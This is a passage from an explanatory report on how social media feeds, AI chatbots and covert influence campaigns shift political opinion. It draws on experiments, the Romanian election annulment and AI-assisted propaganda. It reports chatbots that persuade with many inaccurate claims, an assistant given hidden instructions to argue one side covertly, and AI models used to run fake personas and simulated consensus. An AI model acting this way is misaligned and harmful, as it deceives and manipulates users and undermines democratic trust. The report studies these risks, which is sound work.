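Opinions about policies and current events moved by about 0.1 standard deviations in the X and creator experiments, while re-ranking posts for six months moved affective polarization by about 0.03. These figures cover different outcomes, but they suggest that a feed can more easily change what people think about an investigation or a war than how they feel about the parties. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found no clear effect on partisanship and affective polarization combined, but their interval ran from about −0.04 to 0.03 standard deviations,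 so they could have missed an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found.

Small changes may still matter if they last, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. The creators' influence on policy views and voting preferences was weaker in January than at election time, but the difference in donations remained. On X, people kept following the accounts they had started to follow, so the algorithm could continue to influence them even if it were turned off. However, the researchers did not move those people back to a chronological feed and survey them months later. Stray and colleagues measured effects only while their ranking systems were running, so they cannot say what happens when a feed returns to normal.

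The direction of the effects depended on the content. X's algorithm moved people to the right in 2023, progressive creators moved people to the left in 2024, and hostile posts made people colder towards the other party. An algorithm that moves opinion one way this year could therefore move it the other way after a change in its weights, its owner or the posts that attract the most engagement.

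## How persuasive are conversations with AI systems, in experiments and in ordinary use?

In experiments, a single conversation with an AI system often moves people's political opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, far more than most of the adverts and feed changes described above did. Chatbots seem to have much less influence in ordinary use, partly because people seldom discuss politics with them.

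### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments, run from December 2024 to May 2025 with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated how much they agreed with a political position, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. The positions covered 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

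Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of their effect remained.

The researchers also compared several ways to make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Training a model with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
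| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

Using ten times as much computing power is enormously expensive, while writing a new instruction costs nothing. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the researchers attribute the gap between them to post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. Among commercial models, size did not predict persuasiveness well.

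The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone without access to the largest models could therefore still build a persuasive chatbot, and an AI company's safeguards would not prevent it.

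The gain from personal information has an interval from 0.22 to 0.64 points, too small for most studies of tailoring to detect.

### Facts, true and false

The models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than that basic instruction to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing personal experiences. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

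Many of the additional claims were wrong. Overall, the researchers' automated fact-checker rated 81% of claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had instructions to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16%. The number of inaccurate claims in a typical conversation therefore rose from roughly

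5.6 × 0.16 = 0.9 to 22.1 × 0.297 = 6.6.

The false claims may be a side effect of asking for so many facts, since a model can run out of true ones that support its case. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. This result gives no sign that a chatbot has to make false claims to persuade people, though the test is weak because the increase was so small.

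Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether chatbots could also change people's choice of candidate. They randomly assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in a national election. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports that the conversations changed preferences more than video adverts typically do, and that relevant facts and evidence again accounted for most of the effect.

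In the American experiment, about one participant in 25 changed their choice, according to The Spokesman-Review. Futurism puts the figure at one in 21 for the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris and one in 35 for the chatbot supporting Donald Trump. The Harris chatbot told one Trump supporter about her record on privacy law and children's rights in California, and about the Trump Organization's $1.6 million fine for tax fraud. The supporter replied that Harris was starting to look trustworthy.

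For comparison, Kalla and Broockman's average estimate for ordinary campaign contact, taken literally, was one voter persuaded in 800. But many people in those field experiments never opened the door or read the leaflet, whereas Lin and colleagues' participants had all agreed to have the conversation. The researchers in the field experiments also measured the effects close to election day.

### AI against expert persuaders

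Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who persuade for a living or for sport. Over four experiments, 6,923 people in the UK had 18,978 text conversations, and the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The first three experiments covered ten policy issues. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat about something other than politics:

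| Persuader | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments was reliably better than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

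The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by 1 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI in the same experiment was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

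The coached debaters matched the AI's persuasiveness only when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The difference was then 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

Hackenburg and colleagues infer that the AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information. The limits on the AI cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. They also lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned, by nearly twice as much as they lowered ratings of how well the AI had understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

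This is good evidence that volume matters, but the limits changed the length, speed and content of messages together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of claims. It also doesn't show why more claims persuade. Each one might add a little, a longer list might more often include the argument that matters to a particular person, or people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case.

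Another possibility is that people argue back less against an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that its long, rapid messages may leave less opportunity to think of objections. If so, its effects should wear off faster than those of human persuaders, because opinions formed without much thought tend not to last. The follow-up, five to ten months later, found no sign of this. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI had kept 14% of its effect and the humans 5%.

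Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. If people cannot filter out errors, accuracy depends on whoever builds the chatbot and writes its instructions.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7-pence difference is more certain. When participants got another £1 about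 four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

All of these conversations were in writing and between strangers. Canvassers usually work face to face, where a long, instant answer full of statistics might be less of an advantage, and a friend's opinion may count for more than a stranger's. The researchers also stopped people from pasting in prepared text, which kept out AI-written messages but slowed the debaters.

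### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to a conversation on a topic that the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a chatbot can do when people use it for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

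- 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant.
- 632 people used the ordinary assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The assistant's hidden instruction was to wait for a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, and then add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation. All participants could earn $4 a week for having at least ten conversations.

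After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with an interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The result was statistically significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test, which checks for a shift in one direction. The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes/no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert arguments shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The interval for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert effect might be zero or large enough to decide a close referendum.

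In the covert group, 40% of people never saw the assistant mention basic income. After five weeks, only a third had seen it do so. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested questions about money to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. The estimated effect on those people is therefore about

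0.034 ÷ 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations,

still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. One likely reason is that the covert arguments were so short. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier chats offered more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, but their opinions did not move further.

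The timing of the measurements also makes the gap look larger. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, while people in the covert group might have seen their last argument weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect faded like GPT-4o's in the British experiments, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, twice the effect of the covert arguments on people who encountered them. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks later but did not run it, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 lasted.

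### What the field test leaves open

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy. Their evidence is strong for the case they tested, in which a company adds one cautious instruction about one issue. It is stronger because they chose an issue on which they expected opinions to change easily.

A company could make its chatbot try harder to persuade users, but they might notice. Even the cautious version led people to rate the assistant as slightly more biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and slightly more intent on persuading them (by 0.13), and made them a little less willing to keep using it. They did not send significantly fewer messages, but they were paid to use the assistant. Outsiders could also look for a hidden slant by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

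The experiment is less informative about a chatbot that leans the same way on many issues, because such a chatbot would not need to steer conversations towards one topic. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A general slant could affect all of those conversations, and small shifts on taxes, policing and immigration might add up to a change in how someone votes. Such a slant would also leave more evidence for outsiders to find. The experiment's eight weeks are also short compared with years of daily use, though the weekly surveys gave no sign that the effect was growing.

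The biggest gap concerns people who raise a political topic themselves, though a pilot study on the same platform gives some idea of what might happen. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health with a random half of them, and to be balanced with the rest. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on basic income. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and no longer detectable after about nine weeks. A hidden instruction can therefore shift opinions fairly well, at least for a while, once a conversation is on the subject it targets.

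Such conversations are rare. In the same week's data, 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting about once every 20 weeks, on average. But if 100 million people each had ten conversations a week, 0.01% would still come to 100,000 requests for voting recommendations every week.

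### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Some campaigns tried to start these conversations by text message. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a Republican strategist said that a person nearly always writes the first message and the AI takes over if the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots. These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what each voter cares about, so the campaign gets new behavioural data as well as a chance to persuade.

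In one campaign, only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to the chatbot (Tadepalli, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026). Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group that supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted over 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%, as Wisconsin Public Radio reported in *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but the result cannot show whether the chatbot helped.

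Companies that sell the service give higher figures. A partner at one of them, Vector Political, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. But he also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. The figures could be consistent if many people received several texts, or sent a reply too short to count as a conversation.

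Suppose a campaign texts 1,000,000 voters, 1.7% reply, and each conversation is as persuasive as those in Lin and colleagues' American experiment:

1,000,000 × 0.017 × 0.04 = 680 changed votes.

This estimate is probably too high. If a conversation needs at least ten texts to have that effect, and only 10% to 20% of the people who reply get that far, the total falls to between about 70 and 140. Some of those who reply will also be supporters already. A better chatbot would not help much, because even one that was twice as persuasive would reach the same 17,000 people.

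### Is attention the lasting limit?

Simon thinks getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign would pay $48 to $75 for each voter a chatbot persuades, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Running the chatbot costs almost nothing, but the total falls by only a quarter to a half because the campaign still has to find people who will talk to the chatbot.

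Tadepalli similarly argues that people in experiments volunteer their attention and probably do not hold their views very strongly. He adds that if AI had swayed the midterms, Republicans should have beaten their polls, since they did most of the spending on AI-generated adverts. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

The reply rates support his case better than the polls do. Adverts also differ from conversations, and a polling error of four points could easily hide a one-point effect. Hackenburg and colleagues, who found the largest advantage for AI, also accept that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness for mass influence. The median conversation in their policy experiments lasted 14 minutes, and few people outside a paid study will spend that long debating a stranger by text.

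The limit may weaken as people bring political questions to assistants they already use. Velez and colleagues expect this may create more opportunities for persuasion. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who used AI to research their ballots before the midterms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles asked Claude how to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two in the mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of Nithya Raman, a city council member. She had asked for the recommendation, so nobody had to compete for her attention.

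Growth in political conversations with AI systems seems modest so far. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found that the share of conversations about politics rose by about 20% in states with primaries in May 2026, but from a base of only half a percent. Only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. These figures cover only Claude, and people may use ChatGPT or Gemini differently.

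An AI assistant can influence voters even if nobody intended it to. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots got facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates. Chatbots can also be useful. In three experiments with nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who supported no party, a chatbot that explained where the parties stood had large effects on what people knew (Macdonald, 2026).

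Personal agents such as Meta's Muse could weaken the limit further. Many times a day, an agent that reads the news and sorts messages for its user selects what that user sees, without needing a long debate. It could also make outside persuasion harder by deleting campaign texts before the user reads them. None of the experiments above tested an assistant in that role. To measure its influence, researchers could randomly vary how volunteers' agents select political news, then follow the volunteers' opinions for a year.

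## What have covert influence campaigns achieved?

Covert campaigns have put posts in front of millions of people, and suspicion of one led a Romanian court to cancel a presidential election. There is still no good evidence that such a campaign has changed enough votes to decide an election, but the studies are too limited to rule it out everywhere.

An influence operation differs from an open campaign mainly in what it hides. When a party advertises under its own name, people can take the source into account. The people running an influence operation hide the sponsor, often by posing as ordinary citizens. They coordinate their accounts, so dozens of people who seem to have reached the same opinion independently may be following one plan. Some buy or fake likes, followers and comments to make a view look popular. These features don't always occur together. Real supporters can coordinate openly,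 and an influencer who hides a payment may have a real audience.

Operators otherwise use the same tools as advertisers and politicians. They can buy targeted adverts, see which posts get a reaction and make more of those. Fake popularity can mislead readers. It can also distort what appears in feeds, because feeds use engagement to rank posts and platforms cannot always tell which likes came from real people.

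### The Internet Research Agency

The best-studied operation is the Internet Research Agency's campaign during the 2016 US election. Staff at the agency, a Russian organisation with close links to the government, posed as Americans on social media. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian state-sponsored content over two years.

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues put the equivalent figure for Twitter at 32 million Americans in the eight months before the election. They surveyed 1,496 Twitter users several times during the campaign and collected the posts of every account these users followed. They could tell which posts might have appeared in a user's feed, but not which ones the user saw.

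In the last month of the campaign, the average person's feed could have included 4 posts a day from the agency, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Even the 4 is misleading, because a few people accounted for most of the total. Over the whole campaign, 1% of the sample, or about 15 people, had 70% of the potential exposure, and 10% had 98%. If the same shares applied in the last month, the top 1% averaged

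4 × 0.70 ÷ 0.01 = 280 posts a day,

while the least exposed 90% averaged 0.09, or about one post every 11 days. Strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the agency mostly reached people who already favoured its preferred candidate, Donald Trump.

Eady and colleagues compared people's opinions in April with their opinions just before the election and found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinion. For all but one of 18 measures, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Their results don't rule out effects as large as the 0.12 that Gauthier and colleagues found when they switched on X's algorithm.

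Eady and colleagues estimated that votes shifted 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 towards him. They compare this with his 0.77-point win in Wisconsin, which they describe as his closest, although he won Michigan by 0.23 points and Pennsylvania by 0.72. Wisconsin is still a useful benchmark because Clinton would have needed all three states to win.

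The comparison needs two adjustments, because a switch from Clinton to Trump counts twice in his lead and only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. At the top of the interval, the change in Trump's lead among all voters would be

0.78 × 2 × 0.21 = 0.33 points,

if Twitter users were typical voters and equally common in every state. This would have been enough to decide Michigan but not the other two states. However, nobody assigned the posts at random, and the interval does not allow for the bias this may have caused.

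An earlier study by Bail and colleagues also found no substantial effect on six political attitudes and behaviours. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* reports their explanation that the agency's accounts disproportionately reached people who were already polarized. But they studied a single month in late 2017, a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the accounts. A working paper found that people's tweeting changed after the agency's bots contacted them, though its evidence was correlational.

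None of this research covers the agency's activity on Facebook and Instagram, or the hacking and leaking of Democrats' emails, which was a separate Russian operation. Eady and colleagues suggest that the social media campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked.

### The annulled election in Romania

In early November 2024, polls put Călin Georgescu, an independent far-right candidate for president of Romania, below 1%. On 24 November he won the first round with 22.94% of the vote. President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence notes about the campaign on 4 December, and two days later the Constitutional Court cancelled the whole election.

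The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) describes a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Influencers also promoted Georgescu, some without disclosing that they had been paid. TikTok confirmed that one user had paid $381,000 in a month to accounts that supported Georgescu, who declared that he had spent nothing. The service accused TikTok of treating his campaign posts as entertainment and leaving them visible in Romania on election day, after the authorities had asked it to remove them.

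The note contains stronger evidence that supporters were coordinated than that they were fake. TikTok identified 1,183 accounts that used the same campaign hashtag in every video, and found that 76 of them existed only to promote Georgescu while the rest were associated with real people who had posted voluntarily. The 25,000 accounts did not share internet addresses. The Romanian Intelligence Service took this as a sign of the operation's methods, but thousands of unconnected supporters would produce the same pattern.

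It is also unclear who was behind the campaign for Georgescu. The declassified files as a whole describe Romania as a target of Russian hybrid actions, according to Agerpres' *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania* (2024), but the intelligence service's note on TikTok does not name Russia as the campaign's sponsor. The Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported in December 2024 that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that helped Georgescu.

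The court's decision did not depend on how many votes the campaign had won. *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025), a legal summary, lists among the grounds unlabelled campaign material, undeclared funding and the misuse of platforms' algorithms, which gave one candidate an unfair advantage and misinformed voters. When Georgescu appealed to the European Court of Human Rights, it did not assess the evidence, because it ruled in *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) that the right to free elections he relied on covers the election of a legislature, not of a president with powers as limited as those of Romania's.

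TikTok disputes part of the official version of events. bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference* quotes the company as telling the authorities that it had "not found, nor been presented with, any evidence" of the 25,000-account network. The quotation comes from the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a US staff report openly hostile to European platform regulation.

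TikTok did find other fake activity. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) reports that the company identified 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that had posted comments supporting Georgescu and the party AUR. This network was similar in size to the one in the intelligence note, but that does not establish that they were the same. TikTok also blocked or removed 63.8 million fake likes in Romania between September and December 2024, according to VSquare, but that total covers every kind of content.

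In December 2024 the European Commission began investigating how TikTok had managed the risk that its recommendations would be manipulated, as well as the company's rules on political advertising (SCL, *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, 2024). In October 2026 a spokesman said that the Commission was still requesting evidence from TikTok, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). Dumitrescu's *România a trimis la Bruxelles „date confidențiale” privind anularea alegerilor prezidențiale* (2026) reports that the Commission had also received confidential files from Romania about the annulment of its presidential election, and that it expects to finish the investigation at the end of the year. The preliminary finding that the Commission announced against TikTok's "For You" feed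 in November 2026 concerned mental health, not the election.

The number of votes the covert activity won is unknown. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Marcel Ciolacu, who came third and missed the second round. If the people the operation won over would otherwise all have stayed at home, it had to win about one in six of Georgescu's votes to get him into the second round. If they would otherwise have split evenly between his two closest rivals, about 230,000 votes would have been enough.

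The intelligence service estimated that the user who funded the promotion had given over €1 million on TikTok. If €1 million had bought the votes Georgescu needed, each would have cost €3 to €4, far less than the $70 per net vote estimated for the American presidential adverts in 2020. The payments may have been unusually effective because few voters had heard of him and volunteers spread his videos for free. Or perhaps most of his voters would have supported him without the paid promotion.

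The polls leave it unclear whether the TikTok campaign caused Georgescu's rise. A poll on 20 and 21 November put him at 10.6%, less than half his share of the vote three days later. Either his support more than doubled in those three days or the polls had been missing many of his voters, in which case his rise may have begun before the campaign intensified. Albert (2024), in *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, similarly cautions that nobody can know whether stronger action by TikTok would have changed the result.

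### What AI has changed

AI has made covert campaigns cheaper to run and their material easier to translate, but has helped them less in finding an audience. Google reported in January 2025 that state-linked groups used its Gemini models mainly to research, write, translate and adapt material. Iranian groups accounted for about three-quarters of this use.

In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X for several clients. The service used Claude to write posts and to decide when each persona should like, share or comment on other people's posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

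DC Weekly, a propaganda site that posed as a Washington news outlet, provides better evidence on how language models affect the volume of propaganda. Wack and colleagues compared its articles from before and after it began using a language model in September 2023. The site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. All of these cases involve models much weaker than today's. Better models could write more convincingly and manage more accounts with less supervision, but a new account would still start without followers.

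Researchers often describe an operation's spread with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 before he went on to investigate influence operations for Meta and OpenAI:

| Category | How far the operation spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
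| 4 | Mainstream media coverage |
| 5 | Amplification by celebrities or other prominent people |
| 6 | A policy response or other real-world action, or a call for violence |

OpenAI's first report on influence operations, published in May 2024, covered five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates impact from 1 to 6. Tadepalli, who calls such operations "hilariously" ineffective, notes that many had used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

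A Romanian operation that Meta reported in 2025 did little better, despite spending about $177,000 on adverts. About 18,300 accounts followed its pages, so it spent nearly $10 per follower.

DC Weekly got further in late 2023, when it helped to spread a false story that associates of Ukraine's president had bought yachts with American aid. The BBC reported that members of Congress repeated the claim while debating more aid, which would put it in Category 5. AI probably played a supporting role, since the site used it mainly to rewrite other outlets' news, which made the site look genuine.

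The scale measures spread, so a high score does not mean that anyone changed their mind. The Internet Research Agency reached Category 6 in May 2016, when two of its Facebook pages promoted opposing demonstrations outside an Islamic centre in Houston and people turned up to both. The Romanian campaign would also qualify, whether or not it won any votes, because a court cancelled an election over it.

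### Does low engagement mean little harm?

Low engagement is good evidence that a particular operation failed to persuade many people, but weaker evidence about influence operations in general, because researchers can measure engagement only for operations that someone has detected.

Investigators' reports may underrepresent skilled operations. Suppose, hypothetically, that investigators catch 54 of 90 clumsy operations and 1 of 10 skilled ones. Skilled operations then make up less than 2% of those caught but 20% of those still running (9 of 45). The real bias could be smaller or even go the other way, since an operation that attracts a large audience also attracts investigators. Platforms also remove some operations before they have had time to grow. An AI company sees only the operators who use its models, and some operators can run open models on their own computers.

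Many operations also have aims that don't require a large audience. In 2023 American prosecutors charged 34 Chinese police officers with using fake accounts to harass dissidents living abroad. A few dozen threatening messages can frighten one person into silence, even though they would score at the bottom of the Breakout Scale.

Some operations may be aimed at a small group of decision-makers. In 2026 the Midas Project, a group that scrutinises AI companies, reported finding hundreds of fake accounts that argued against export controls on AI chips and in favour of letting Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that posts from unknown accounts changed anyone's mind, but he has no measurements of their effect. If the posts were meant for congressional staff, likes from the public would be a poor measure of whether they worked. A staff member might, for example, conclude from the posts that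 voters cared about the issue.

Fake accounts can also reach readers by commenting on other people's posts. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* describes two experiments on the effects of comments. The researchers, Donati and Song, first advertised posts by the racial justice organisation Color of Change to about 135,000 Facebook users and collected their comments. They then showed some of the posts to about a million new users. Each post appeared with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each.

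Compared with no comments, opposing comments increased reactions, further comments and shares by about 43%, and clicks on the post's link by 15%. Supportive comments had little effect on any of these. Feeds promote posts that get more engagement, so an operation that attacks a post could help it spread. The researchers could not test this because they controlled who saw the posts.

In a separate survey experiment, opposing comments made people's attitudes less progressive and reduced their donations to the organisation by 7.2%. These effects did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats. A couple of opposing comments from strangers can thus increase engagement with a message while making it less persuasive.

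The effect in an ordinary feed is probably much smaller. On Facebook, people had to expand a post to read its comments, and only about 0.3% did so when comments were present. If opposing comments reduce donations by 7.2% among those who open them and have no effect on anyone else, total donations fall by

0.003 × 7.2% = 0.02%,

assuming that the people who open comments usually give as much as everyone else. The loss would be larger on a platform that displays comments more prominently. In the researchers' survey, more than half of American adults said they read comments on social media often or very often. The comments in these experiments came from real people, though, and readers might respond differently to fake ones if they noticed something odd about them.

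Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warned in *Science* in January 2026 that AI could fake agreement on a much larger scale. They describe "swarms" of AI personas that remember past conversations, keep consistent identities, coordinate with each other and adjust their messages to people's reactions. A swarm could join many communities and give each the impression that its members were independently reaching the same opinion. Swarms would also be harder to catch, because investigators often look for accounts that post identical text.

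Their article is a warning about what AI makes possible and contains no measurements of how much a swarm would change people's minds. The comment experiments do not fill this gap, because no participant saw more than two comments. Twenty comments might have ten times the effect of two, or hardly more if readers have already got the point. The covert assistant that Velez and colleagues tested had very little effect over eight weeks, but it was only one assistant and did not try to make an opinion look popular.

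An operation can also do damage when people overestimate its influence. Eady and colleagues link speculation about Russia's influence in 2016 to lasting doubts about whether Trump's victory was legitimate, and suggest that this distrust may have made Americans more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. This effect is at least as hard to measure as a change in votes, because news about an operation reaches people whether or not they saw its posts. Romanian voters may doubt either the first round or the court that cancelled it, depending on whether they believe the intelligence services or Georgescu.

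## What limits have laws and companies set, and do they work?

European law limits how companies use data for adverts, choose who sees them and design feeds, while American law relies mainly on disclosure. The most visible result so far is that Meta and Google stopped selling political adverts in the EU, although no law required them to. There is little good evidence that any of these limits protects people from manipulation, and scholars disagree on what manipulation is.

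### What counts as manipulation?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, without the person being aware of it or easily able to discover it. Persuasion offers reasons that people can weigh, and coercion leaves them only one sensible option. People usually notice both. Manipulators can lie or play on emotions or mental shortcuts. By this definition, a nutrition label is not manipulative, but placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, even though the benefit may justify it.

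Yeung (2016), in *'Hypernudge'*, is more concerned with systems that keep adjusting to each person. A speed hump slows every driver, including ambulance drivers, whereas Google Maps gives each driver separate directions and revises them after a wrong turn. Yeung calls this second kind of influence a hypernudge and thinks it is especially powerful because one company can apply it to millions of people at once. She argues that consent doesn't settle whether a hypernudge is legitimate, because someone who ticks a box today can hardly know what the system will infer about them next month.

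A third view is that influence is legitimate as long as the persuader gives honest reasons, however many people it wins over. Susser and colleagues come close to this when they write that persuading someone is almost always acceptable. By this standard, the AI that beat champion debaters by supplying more facts influenced people legitimately, except where its facts were false.

The three views lead to different conclusions about a hypothetical case based on a real report. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal documents about Facebook's ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this information to target adverts. Suppose a platform predicts on a Sunday night that Lena, who is 19, is feeling low, and uses that prediction to show her an advert for an expensive diet plan.

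Susser and colleagues would call this manipulation if someone chose the moment on purpose and Lena can't easily find out. Yeung would also worry about what follows the advert, because the system will use Lena's reaction to test whether Sunday nights work and to adjust what it shows her next. Someone who cares only about reasons would have a weak defence of the advert even if it described the plan and its price accurately, because the platform chose a moment when Lena was less able to weigh those reasons. An advert for free counselling that used the same data at the same moment would be much easier to justify.

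The requirement of intent is a problem here because a delivery system trained on clicks could learn to show diet adverts to unhappy people without anyone at the company deciding that it should. The effect on Lena would be the same as if someone had intended to exploit her.

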